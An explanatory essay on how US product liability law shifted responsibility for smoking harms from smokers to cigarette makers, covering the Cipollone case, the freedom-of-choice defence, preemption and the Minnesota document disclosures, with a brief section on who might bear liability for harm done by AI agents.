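# How responsibility for smoking moved from smokers to cigarette makers, and what that implies for AI

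## What makes a manufacturer liable for harm to its customers

Product liability is the US law that decides when a company must pay for injuries its product causes. It is mostly state law, much of it made by judges case by case, and the same rules cover cigarettes, cars and power tools. Smokers with lung cancer began suing cigarette makers under these rules in 1954. For about forty years they got nothing, partly because courts and juries tended to treat smoking as the smoker's own choice and few plaintiffs could afford to fight the companies to the end. In the 1990s internal company documents came out, state governments and large groups of people also sued, and the industry agreed to pay more than $200 billion.

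Plaintiffs have since used the same strategy against social media companies and chatbot developers. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a customer with little supervision, raise a further problem because they can do damage that neither the developer nor the customer chose. Who should pay for that damage is largely unsettled.

### Claims against the maker

Anyone who sues a manufacturer over an injury has to bring a recognised legal claim for it and prove each element of that claim. The most general claim is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) explains that a company is negligent when it fails to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take in its place. The person suing must also show that this failure caused a real loss. Evans v. Lorillard, included in the US health department's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, was partly a negligence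 case. Marie Evans started smoking at 13, several years after Lorillard, the maker of Newport, began handing out free cigarettes in her housing project, and she died of lung cancer at 54. In 2010 a Massachusetts jury found for her son.

From the 1960s courts also accepted strict liability, under which the plaintiff must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This was of limited help to smokers, because strict liability works best against a manufacturing defect, an error in making a particular item, and the cigarettes that made people ill had mostly been made as intended. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, wrote that "good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous just because smoking may do harm. Luff argues in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*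 (2015) that this statement stifled tobacco suits for twenty years.

A smoker who wanted to sue over the cigarette itself had to allege a design defect, meaning that every unit sold was unreasonably dangerous as designed and that the maker could have made it safer. *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) describes comparing the product with a "reasonable alternative design" that would have limited foreseeable risks. Most courts weigh the safety gained against the cost of the change, though some still go by what ordinary consumers expect. In *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame*, Berman thinks plaintiffs could seriously consider pointing to e-cigarettes as the safer design. British American Tobacco had a working device that vaporised nicotine without burning it by 1962, but cancelled the project in 1969. A court would first have to accept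 that a vaporiser is a cigarette of another design and not a different product.

Failure to warn is the claim that the maker did not tell users of risks it knew or should have known. Plaintiffs often consider it cheaper and easier to prove than a design defect, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal law required no health warning on cigarette packs until Congress passed a labelling act in 1965, so someone who took up smoking in the 1940s could argue that the companies had let them start without knowing the risks. But courts generally do not require a maker to warn of dangers that are obvious to ordinary consumers.

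Other claims rest on what the company told its customers. Breach of warranty resembles breach of contract. A company is liable if a buyer reasonably relies on its statement about a product and the statement proves untrue, even if the company was not careless. An example of such a statement is the line in old Chesterfield advertisements that "a good cigarette can cause no ills". Fraud also requires that the company knew its statement was false. In a 1998 complaint, reproduced in the US Surgeon General's 2000 report on tobacco, 21 Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurance plans alleged that the cigarette makers had promised to disclose everything material about smoking and health while hiding what they knew about nicotine. Fraud is hard to prove, and plaintiffs in ordinary product cases seldom rely on it if they can bring another claim.

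Public nuisance, which belongs to a different branch of the law, is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as public health or the use of a river. Governments usually bring these claims. Mississippi included one in its 1994 suit against the cigarette makers, the first by a state.

### Defences

Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation* (2022), a guide for the general public, says that cigarette makers argued in the early cases that tobacco was harmless, that something else had caused the plaintiff's cancer, and that smokers had accepted the risk of cancer when they decided to smoke. Douglas, Davis and Beasley, in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States* (2006), find it paradoxical that the companies blamed smokers for ignoring warnings whose accuracy the companies denied. This is ordinary courtroom procedure, since the plaintiff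 carries the burden of proof and a defendant may contest every element and keep fallback arguments that contradict one another.

To overcome the defence of lack of causation, a smoker had to show that smoking can cause lung cancer and that it had caused their own, even when something else, such as working with asbestos, might have been the cause. Scholars disagree about how well this defence worked. Berman writes that it defeated every first-wave claim that reached trial. Luff, following the legal scholar Robert Rabin, writes that juries generally accepted that smoking causes cancer, and that the companies' denials helped them mainly by forcing plaintiffs to pay for experts to dispute them. Both generalise from very few trials, since by Luff's count only 23 of 813 claims had reached trial by 1992.

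Assumption of risk is the argument that the plaintiff understood the danger and voluntarily accepted it. In smoking cases it becomes the freedom-of-choice defence, which holds that smokers are responsible because they knew the risk and chose to take it. The argument has a real moral basis, since adults take many known risks for pleasure, and few people think the seller of a motorcycle or a bottle of whisky should insure the buyer against all of them. The 1965 labelling act strengthened the defence by requiring a warning on every pack, which the companies could point to in court. Berman writes that in the 1980s, when the industry could no longer credibly deny the harm, it argued that the risks had been common knowledge.

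Under the older rules, a plaintiff who had assumed the risk, or whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury at all, recovered nothing. Most states have since moved to comparative fault, under which the jury divides the blame in percentages and the plaintiff's damages fall accordingly. Take a smoker with a loss of $100,000 whom the jury finds 80% at fault, the share that a New Jersey jury gave the smoker Rose Cipollone in 1988. Under "pure" comparative fault the smoker collects the company's share of the loss:

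$100,000 × (100% − 80%) = $20,000

Under "modified" comparative fault, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame collects nothing, so the same finding would leave the smoker with $0. A smoker who is 40% at fault collects $60,000 under either rule. Some states also bar a plaintiff who is exactly half at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*. States also change their rules. Florida's current statute, which dates from 2023, generally bars plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault, according to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*.

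Jurors seem to respond to the rule, used in modified comparative negligence states, that a plaintiff who is mostly at fault recovers nothing. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analysed jury findings from nearly 1,000 negligence suits and found that juries in these states were substantially less likely to find a plaintiff more than 50% at fault. They interpret this as juries manipulating the percentages. If they are right, a percentage of fault is partly a decision about whether the plaintiff should get any money, so we should be careful about treating it as a measure of blame.

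Under preemption, a federal law can displace state law, including the right to sue under it, so a claim can be barred before a jury weighs it. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal labelling law barred claims that a company should have warned more in its advertising or promotion if it had printed the required warnings. The law did not bar claims about the design of the cigarette. Manufacturers generally favour uniform national rules over fifty sets of state rules. Consumer advocates and plaintiffs' lawyers answer that strong liability gives companies a reason to make safe products and compensates people who get hurt.

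### Discovery, punitive damages and mass cases

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It is the main way for a plaintiff to find out what a company knew. It is also expensive, and a rich defendant can make it more expensive. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds, wrote in a memo to colleagues that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money.

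The tactic worked because plaintiffs' lawyers in these cases took a share of the winnings instead of a fee, so they earned nothing unless they won at trial and again on appeal. It also depended on few smokers suing. According to the Surgeon General's report, if thousands sued at once, judges would set firm trial dates and combine cases to clear their dockets, and the industry could no longer concentrate its lawyers on a handful of opponents.

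If a company's conduct was especially bad, a jury can punish it by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the loss. Juries have awarded very large punitive damages against tobacco companies, but most were later reduced or thrown out. Of the 13 punitive awards between 1999 and 2010 that HHS lists, five ended at zero and only two survived in full. One jury awarded a California smoker $28 billion, but the figure was $13.8 million after a retrial on punitive damages. In 2003, in a case about an insurance company, the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. This guideline has exceptions, and in Oregon an award of $79.5 million to a smoker's widow survived every appeal, although it was nearly a hundred times the compensation the jury had awarded her.

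In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar injury. In Broin v. Philip Morris, about 60,000 nonsmoking flight attendants sued this way over smoke in aircraft cabins, and they settled in 1997 for a $300 million medical research fund. Most tobacco class actions failed, however, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to let a nationwide class of addicted smokers go ahead because the legal standards differed from state to state. Defendants can also object to classes of smokers because the freedom-of-choice defence depends on what each smoker knew and why she went on smoking, which may differ a good deal from one smoker to the next.

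When thousands of similar suits remain separate, a judge can pick a few for early test trials, known as bellwethers. Each verdict normally binds only the parties to that trial, but both sides use it to estimate what the remaining cases are worth, and often to settle them.

### The three waves of tobacco litigation

Scholars usually divide the US cases into three waves, which Douglas and colleagues date to 1954–1973, 1983–1992 and 1994 onward, though others date the end of the first wave several years differently. The first wave followed early publicity about smoking and lung cancer. Individual smokers and their families sued, mostly for negligence, misrepresentation and breach of warranty; the companies never settled, and no plaintiff won. In the second wave, plaintiffs had better-funded lawyers, some with money and experience from asbestos cases, who could pay for extensive discovery. Strict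 liability had become a common theory by then, and under comparative fault a smoker who was slightly to blame could still win. Even so, the first two waves produced only one verdict for a plaintiff, in Cipollone v. Liggett, and an appeals court reversed it. The third wave began in February 1994, when the Food and Drug Administration and ABC News reported that cigarette makers were controlling the nicotine in their products. Plaintiffs now had extensive evidence from inside the companies. Classes of smokers began to sue, as did the states, most of which settled in the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases decided at trial between 1995 and 2005.

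### AI agents and the parties to an AI dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts. A chatbot asked about flights produces text and the reader decides what to do next, whereas an agent told to book the cheapest flight runs the searches, fills in the forms and pays.

In most tobacco suits, a user sues a maker, but a dispute over AI may involve more parties. The maker designs and sells the product, and may be a cigarette manufacturer or the developer of an AI model or agent. The deployer is a business that uses an AI system in its own service or operations, whether or not it built the system, such as a travel company that runs a booking agent on another firm's model. The user instructs or talks to the system, and corresponds to the smoker. A bystander is harmed by a product without using it, like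 the flight attendants in Broin or a stranger whose account an agent charges by mistake. The freedom-of-choice defence is weak against bystanders because they did not choose to use the product.

One company can be both maker and deployer. The agent itself cannot be sued or made to pay damages, because US law does not recognise software as a person. Except where one of the few statutes written for AI applies, courts have to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved, using the same claims and defences they applied to cigarettes.

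Liability for AI agents may or may not shift as it did for smoking, depending in part on three conditions that plaintiffs relied on in the tobacco cases. The first is known harm. A maker can often defend against a failure-to-warn claim by showing that it had no reasonable way of knowing about the danger, but company documents showed that by the 1960s several cigarette makers had found in their own laboratories that tar causes cancer in animals. The second is concealment, since hiding such knowledge supports a claim of fraud and can justify punitive damages. The third is addictive design, because it is harder to argue that smokers freely chose to continue if the maker deliberately kept them dependent on nicotine.

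## Cipollone v. Liggett and the freedom-of-choice defence

Rose Cipollone, a smoker from New Jersey, and her husband Antonio sued three cigarette makers in August 1983. Their case lasted nine years and gave smokers their only jury win in the first two waves of tobacco litigation, though the family never collected any money. The case also documents the freedom-of-choice defence unusually well, because the jurors had to answer written questions about both Cipollone's conduct and the companies', and some of the defence lawyers' trial preparation later became public.

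### Rose Cipollone's smoking and the 1988 verdict

Cipollone started smoking in 1942, at 16. According to the Third Circuit's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990), an appeals court opinion that sets out the trial evidence, she chose Liggett's Chesterfields because she wanted to look like the glamorous women in the advertisements. Liggett also advertised them as "mild", which she took to mean safe. In a 1952 advertisement, Liggett told readers to "play safe" and reported that a medical specialist had examined a group of Chesterfield smokers over six months and found no harm to their noses or throats. In 1955 she switched to L&M, a filter brand that Liggett advertised as "just what the doctor ordered". From 1968 she smoked Philip Morris brands and then one of Lorillard's.

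Rose Cipollone smoked one to two packs a day for about forty years. Doctors found lung cancer in 1981 and told her to stop smoking, but she continued until surgeons removed a lung in 1982, then sometimes smoked in secret. She quit in 1983, when she was terminally ill, and died the next year. Her husband continued the suit, and when he died their son took it over.

Judge H. Lee Sarokin threw out the claim that the companies should have sold a safer cigarette, because the plaintiff had too little evidence that the lack of one caused Rose Cipollone's death. He let the jury consider whether the companies had conspired to hide the dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms' Trial to Continue* quotes him as saying that jurors could find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results".

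The jurors found no fraud or conspiracy, but they found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966. They also found that its failure to do so was a cause of Cipollone's smoking, and that the smoking was a cause of her cancer. But they decided that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger, and they assigned her 80% of the responsibility. New Jersey barred plaintiffs who were more than half at fault from recovering damages, so the failure-to-warn claim yielded none.

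The only award was $400,000 to her husband for breach of warranty, based on Liggett's advertising before 1966. Comparative fault did not apply to this claim. The appeals court later explained that a smoker who knew the dangers could not have believed advertisements promising that the cigarettes were safe, so the warranty claim already depended on what she knew.

### How the defence works

In 1983 or 1984 lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which defended Philip Morris and Lorillard in the case, held mock trials to see which arguments worked. Risi and Proctor quote their conclusions in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*. "The well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff," the lawyers wrote. They found that the companies did better when jurors thought about the smoker's choices and history than when they thought about the safety of cigarettes or corporate misconduct.

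The defence first argues that the danger of smoking is common knowledge, because the public has heard about it for decades and every pack has carried a warning since 1966. Cigarette makers have often hired historians to testify about how much the press covered the danger. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* counted forty historians who had testified for the industry and two who had testified for smokers. Risi and Proctor object that the industry's historians look at the warnings in old newspapers but never at the cigarette advertisements or the companies' own documents.

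Defence lawyers then try to show that the smoker in the case was warned of the dangers. Mock jurors rated Cipollone and her family as by far the plaintiff's worst witnesses and the defendants' best. Her husband had urged her to stop since they married in 1947 and showed her news reports linking smoking to cancer and heart disease, and other relatives warned her too. When she developed a bad cough, apparently before 1966, she prayed to a saint that she wouldn't get cancer.

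In closing arguments, defence lawyers also describe a smoker who liked cigarettes and had no real interest in quitting, which makes ignoring a warning look like a considered decision. Surveys make this harder to believe of smokers in general. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, an analysis of Philip Morris International's public statements, cites research in which about 90% of smokers in four countries wanted to quit and regretted ever starting. However, regret does not prove that the original choice was not free.

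The last step in the defence is to argue that the smoker could have quit. A former head of RJ Reynolds asked how cigarettes could be addictive if almost 43 million Americans had given them up. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, reply that people also give up heroin, and that addiction reduces the freedom to quit without removing it. In more recent trials, defence lawyers have conceded that nicotine is addictive but denied that the plaintiff was addicted. Risi and Proctor call this a Catch-22, because the defence treats a smoker who quit as never addicted and one who failed as not motivated enough.

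### The language of choice

Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, searched industry documents, legal materials and media coverage to see how tobacco companies talked about responsibility. They found that the industry rarely used the words "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". In public relations that phrase meant liberty and the right to smoke, while in litigation it meant that people who choose to smoke are solely to blame for their injuries. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the courtroom argument influenced the public one and helped to shift responsibility onto customers.

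Risi and Proctor compared the words used by each side in closing arguments from 159 Florida trials between 2008 and 2016, about 21 million words in all. They gave each term a score from 0, if only the defence used it, to 1, if only plaintiffs did. "Customer" scored 0.94 and "killed" 0.85, while "passed away" scored 0.17. Plaintiffs' lawyers talked about what "they", the companies, had done, while defence lawyers talked about what "he" or "she", the smoker, had decided.

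"Free choice" appeared 450 times in plaintiffs' closing arguments and only 32 times in the defence's. Plaintiffs' lawyers often quoted a 1980 industry memo: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'" Defence lawyers still argued that smokers had chosen freely, but used words like "decision" and "risk". These counts need not contradict Friedman and colleagues, who looked at a wider range of material. Florida plaintiffs in these trials also had to prove addiction, which gave their lawyers a special reason to attack the phrase.

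Neither group of researchers is neutral. Proctor has testified for smokers, and two of Friedman's co-authors, Daynard and Gottlieb, work for a project that supports suits against the industry. Risi and Proctor published their data and code, so their word counts are easy to check, but the counts do not show whether the choice of words changed any verdicts.

### Denying the harm while saying everyone knew

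For decades the companies said in public that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, while their lawyers told juries that the plaintiff had known it was dangerous. Cipollone had often read industry statements that the link was unproven. She testified that because she found it so hard to stop, "maybe" she had not wanted to believe the reports about cancer. She also thought that "tobacco companies wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you". Her lawyers could use this to argue that the denials had reassured her. The defence could answer that her prayers and her switches to supposedly safer brands showed she knew of the danger.

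The companies could win without persuading a jury of both positions. Cipollone's jurors rejected the denial, finding that smoking had caused her cancer, but the argument about choice was enough to defeat the failure-to-warn claim. In 1985 a law firm working for RJ Reynolds also saw a defence in a smoker's disbelief. It wrote that addiction was irrelevant if a smoker in the 1960s had weighed the alleged risks and was not convinced they were real, because that smoker had no reason to quit.

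Daynard and Gottlieb think jurors see blaming the smoker as common sense, because it seems that only a fool could fail to know that smoking is harmful. Many smokers also blame themselves. "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me," said a focus group participant in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*. Another participant objected that people who did not know what they were smoking had never had the chance to make a responsible decision. Jurors in 1988 had seen warnings on packs for 22 years, which may have made it hard for them to imagine starting to smoke in 1942.

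Daynard and Gottlieb point out that a defendant who relies on assumption of risk generally has to show that the plaintiff understood the specific danger, and that a vague sense that smoking is unhealthy should not be enough. They cite a survey of more than 3,000 adults, reported in 1999, when every pack had carried a warning for more than thirty years. Only 40% of current smokers in the survey thought their own risk of cancer was above average.

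### The best case for the defence

Still, I think the defence deserves to be taken seriously.

Adults are free to take known risks, including smoking. *Tobacco harm reduction* quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote in a 2001 Supreme Court case that "the sale and use of tobacco products by adults is a legal activity". Tens of millions of Americans heard the same warnings as Cipollone and quit. She had more warning than most, from her family as well as from the packs, and she cut down substantially during her first pregnancy, so she had some control over her smoking. If a person with that much information keeps smoking for decades, it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible.

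The freedom-of-choice argument is weaker for someone who started smoking as a teenager, before warnings appeared, and was already addicted when they did. It also depends on smokers having accurate information. O'Connor went on to write that adults have an interest in receiving truthful information about tobacco, and a company that misleads its customers makes their choice less informed.

### How the warning label became a shield

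The labels began as a regulation the industry had not asked for. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) recounts that after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Before the commission enforced the rule, Congress passed the 1965 labelling act, which required a milder warning, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and only on packs. The act also prohibited any requirement for health statements in advertisements, partly to protect the national economy from inconsistent regulations.

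In 1969 Congress strengthened the label to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The act also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

In Cipollone the companies argued that the labelling law preempted much of the lawsuit, apparently the first time they had used the law this way. Sarokin rejected the argument in 1984, but the Third Circuit accepted it in 1986 and barred claims over the companies' advertising, promotion and warnings after 1965.

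As a result, jurors in the 1988 trial could count Cipollone's smoking after 1965 against her but could not consider what Liggett did in the same years. Her husband's lawyers pointed out that jurors would have to reject the claim if they found her 80% responsible over her whole life, even if they thought Liggett 67% responsible for her smoking up to 1966. In 1990 the Third Circuit agreed that this was unfair and ordered a new trial on failure to warn. Nobody could tell how much of the 80% came from the later years, so the figure is poor evidence of how the jury would have judged her earlier smoking.

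The court also took away the $400,000, because Liggett should have had the chance to prove that Cipollone did not believe its advertisements.

The Supreme Court took up preemption in 1992. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 act did not bar suits for damages at all. They split over the 1969 act. Justice John Paul Stevens and three others held that it barred some claims, three justices would have barred none, and two would have barred all of them. Stevens's middle position decided the outcome:

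| Claim about conduct after the 1969 act | Result |
|---|---|
| The company should have put more or clearer warnings in its advertising or promotion | Barred |
| Its advertising undercut the warning on the pack | Barred |
| It was negligent in testing or research | Allowed |
| It broke a promise made in its advertising | Allowed |
| It lied about material facts | Allowed |
| It hid facts that state law required it to disclose by some route other than advertising | Allowed |
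| It conspired with other companies to deceive the public | Allowed |

Stevens reasoned that having to pay damages can control a company's behaviour as effectively as a regulation, so a damages suit can impose a "requirement". Justice Harry Blackmun, who would have let all the claims proceed, answered that the effect of such suits on a manufacturer is only indirect. The economist Viscusi argues in *Cigarette Warnings* that Stevens's opinion got the most important economic issues right.

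The ruling was a partial win for the Cipollones. It reopened the claim that Liggett should have warned Rose Cipollone between 1966 and 1968, the last years she smoked its brands. It also left smokers free to sue over lies and concealment, but to win they would need evidence of what the companies had known.

### Outspending the plaintiff

The family dropped the suit less than five months later, on 5 November 1992. The encyclopedia entry *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* attributes this to nine years of expensive litigation with another trial still ahead. They had also lost Sarokin, who had to leave the case after suggesting in another smoker's case that the industry was hiding evidence. In that case, *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, he had written that all too often in business "concealment is chosen over disclosure, sales over safety, and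 money over morality".

Cigarette makers knew that cost could end a case. In the memo in which J. Michael Jordan boasted of making the other side spend all its money, he credited an "aggressive posture" on discovery and depositions (interviews under oath before trial). According to the passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo*, this made the cases "extremely burdensome and expensive", particularly for lawyers who worked alone. Expert witnesses could face similar treatment. Proctor told The Nation that he had spent sixteen hours under oath in a room with twelve lawyers, and that the effort to question him and obtain his emails had cost a million dollars.

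In Cipollone, discovery took five years and the trial another four months. The companies did not cause all of the delay, since courts disagreed about preemption and the plaintiff appealed too. But a long case is much harder on a family, and on lawyers who get paid only if they win, than on three large corporations.

Winning a second trial might not have brought the money soon either. Grady Carter won $750,000 from a cigarette maker in 1996, but the company didn't pay until 2001, after it had run out of appeals. According to HHS, his case was the first in which a cigarette maker paid a verdict.

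The day after the Cipollones withdrew their lawsuit, the Tobacco Products Liability Project (1992) opened a conference in Boston on what plaintiffs should do next. The organisers devoted the first morning to "avoiding victim-blaming".

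## How the cigarette makers' internal documents became public

Most of the evidence that smokers still needed after Cipollone was in the companies' files. It came out between 1994 and 1998 through a leak, a company scientist who went public, a cigarette maker that changed sides, and a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota.

### The Brown & Williamson leak

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US cigarette maker and a subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT). The firm had hired him to help catalogue Brown & Williamson's documents. According to PBS, what he read outraged him so much that he began smuggling papers out.

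On 12 May 1994 a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher and critic of the industry at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz (1996), in *Stubbing out the truth*, recalls that the only return address was "Mr Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip Doonesbury. Journalists and members of Congress also received leaked papers.

Brown & Williamson suspected Williams almost at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reported that he had failed to appear in Louisville for court-ordered questioning. The company also sued the University of California to have the papers removed from its library. The university argued that the papers were already in the public domain and that scholars should be able to read them. The courts sided with the university, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's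 *Litigation Documents*.

In July 1995 the Journal of the American Medical Association published a series of analyses by Glantz and his colleagues on the company's research into nicotine addiction, its influence over outside scientists and its plans for avoiding lawsuits. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the introduction to the series, explains that they also used papers from Congress and from a former BAT officer.

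Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former chief scientist, could explain from experience how the company worked. CBS interviewed him for 60 Minutes in 1995 but didn't broadcast the interview until February 1996 because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. A company can discredit a former employee by questioning his motives more easily than it can discredit its own memos.

### Liggett breaks with the industry

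Liggett, which Rose Cipollone's family had sued, was by then the smallest of the big cigarette makers. In 1996 it became the first to settle with state governments, and it settled with more in 1997. It also publicly accepted that smoking causes disease and is addictive. No other company had conceded either point when *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) described the Minnesota case. All three writers were lawyers for the state, so theirs is one side's account, but they quote the documents and court orders at length.

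Liggett's admission was useful to plaintiffs, though a small company that needed a settlement had good reason to say what the states wanted to hear. Its files were probably more useful. To settle with Minnesota, Liggett had to waive its attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets clients keep legal advice confidential. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 Liggett documents, arguing that companies that defend themselves jointly share the privilege, so Liggett could not waive it alone.

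### Minnesota's demand for the files

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota had sued the industry in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Many observers thought the leak and earlier lawsuits had already exposed most of what mattered. As early as 1992, the legal scholar Robert Rabin had thought new suits were unlikely to turn up egregious evidence of a cover-up.

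The companies offered to give Minnesota only the documents they had produced in earlier cases. The state refused, and Ciresi and colleagues report how much more it got:

| Company | Pages produced before Minnesota sued | Pages produced in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| BAT | None | Several million |

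The defendants' documents came to about 35 million pages. To search them, Minnesota wanted the indexes that the companies' lawyers had begun compiling in the 1980s, after Cipollone sued. RJ Reynolds said that it had spent $90 million on its indexes and that they were lawyers' work, which the other side normally cannot see. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ordered the companies to hand over only basic facts from the indexes, such as dates, authors and titles. He calculated that without them, five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost after sixteen months.

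The cigarette makers' lawyers also claimed not to understand the terms "addictive" and "smoking and health" in Minnesota's requests. Philip Morris did not search the files of its foreign affiliates, including a laboratory in Cologne where it did some of its most important health research. Fitzpatrick called this failure "an egregious attempt to hide information". A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, Philip Morris's former research director, included the instruction "Ship all documents to Cologne". When Minnesota's lawyers asked Osdene about it, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

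### How research became a legal secret

Attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice and the lawyer's answers. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither is meant to cover ordinary scientific work, and a company can't make an existing report secret by sending a copy to its lawyer.

Cigarette makers nevertheless claimed legal privilege for many documents about scientific research. RJ Reynolds withheld more than 19,000 documents about research into smoking and health, roughly 40% of its privilege claims. One was "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies", a 1955 report by its scientist Alan Rodgman. In the list of withheld documents it gave Minnesota, the company described this only as a report to help its lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue". Another of its scientists, Frank Colby, had written more than 2,500 reports that the company said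 were for its legal department. Asked under oath whether his analysis was really for the whole company, he replied that it was "channeled through the lawyers".

Lawyers also influenced which studies took place. In a 1954 newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", every leading US cigarette maker except Liggett promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for it. Besides its ordinary grants, the council funded "special projects" that industry lawyers chose. According to a Liggett document, a proposal that the council's scientific director disliked became a "lawyers' special project". The companies then claimed the results were privileged.

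In 1970 RJ Reynolds closed a laboratory known as the "mouse house", where early tests had found emphysema in mice that inhaled smoke, and fired 26 scientists. The company said it had business reasons. According to a BAT memo, it closed the laboratory after the president of Philip Morris complained, because the US companies had a "tacit agreement" not to do such work in-house. Mark Gehan, a lawyer whom Fitzpatrick appointed as special master to examine the privilege claims, found that the companies had probably made such an agreement.

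### The crime-fraud exception

Attorney-client privilege exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers, but it does not protect communications that help a client commit a crime or fraud. To use this crime-fraud exception, Minnesota had to offer preliminary evidence that the communications furthered a fraud and were closely related to it. It did not have to prove the fraud as it would at trial. The exception applies only to continuing or future wrongdoing, so a client who asks a lawyer how to deal with a past fraud generally keeps the privilege.

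*Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc* (Imwinkelried and McCall, 1999) explains the alleged fraud. The companies had promised the public that they would conduct research and disclose the results. According to Gehan, they planned all along to release the findings that suited them and suppress the rest, and they sent research through lawyers so they could call it privileged. On this theory, the lawyers' involvement was part of the deception. Judge Sarokin had accepted a similar argument in Haines in 1992, but an appeals court overturned his decision on procedural grounds.

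Fitzpatrick ruled in May 1997 that Minnesota had shown enough for the exception to apply. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

He then had to decide which documents to release. The companies eventually claimed privilege over about 230,000. Fitzpatrick calculated that reviewing even 150,000 of them, at five minutes each, would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years of one lawyer's time. He had them sorted by subject instead, and Gehan read random samples from each category. When the companies' lawyers learned which documents Gehan had picked, they promptly withdrew many of their privilege claims over them. In February 1998, with the trial already under way, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, and Fitzpatrick agreed.

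Robert Weber, a lawyer for RJ Reynolds, told the Minnesota Daily that a court should not take away the privilege "without looking at the documents". A Philip Morris lawyer warned that the memos contained lawyers' views of the strengths and weaknesses of the case (Stawicki, 1998, *Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents*). These were serious objections, since a sample can't show that every document in a category lacks genuine legal advice. But the companies had made individual review impractical by claiming privilege over so many documents, and they had several chances to defend their claims to Gehan. The Minnesota Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility" and declined to intervene. On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court also refused to block the release.

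Imwinkelried and McCall agree that Minnesota should have got the research, but they worry about the reasoning, because a company may do fewer safety studies if plaintiffs can easily obtain them. This concern applies to any maker that tests its own product for dangers, including an AI developer. Imwinkelried and McCall would create a separate privilege for honest self-examination, which a company would lose if it misled people by disclosing only part of what it found. Under that rule, the cigarette makers would still have had to hand over the research.

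### What the documents proved

One of the best-known documents is a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." So a senior executive understood that nicotine was addictive 25 years before the US Surgeon General declared it to be. In 1988 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, was still telling the press that claims of addiction "contradict common sense". The memo makes such statements hard to defend, though it does not prove an intention to deceive.

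A 1958 report is better evidence of what the industry believed about cancer. Three British scientists, at least one of them from BAT, had visited US cigarette makers and industry researchers to find out whether they accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They wrote that everyone they met, with one exception, "believed that smoking causes lung cancer". The companies they visited included Liggett, whose L&M cigarettes Rose Cipollone was smoking at the time. The report is a second-hand account of private conversations, and the scientists defined "causes" broadly, to include any chain of events in which smoking was indispensable. Still, it shows that people in the industry widely accepted the causal link six years before the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

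To show intent, plaintiffs could use a 1972 Tobacco Institute memo that described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Minnesota also uncovered the 1980 memo about addiction and "free choice" that plaintiffs' lawyers later quoted often in Florida.

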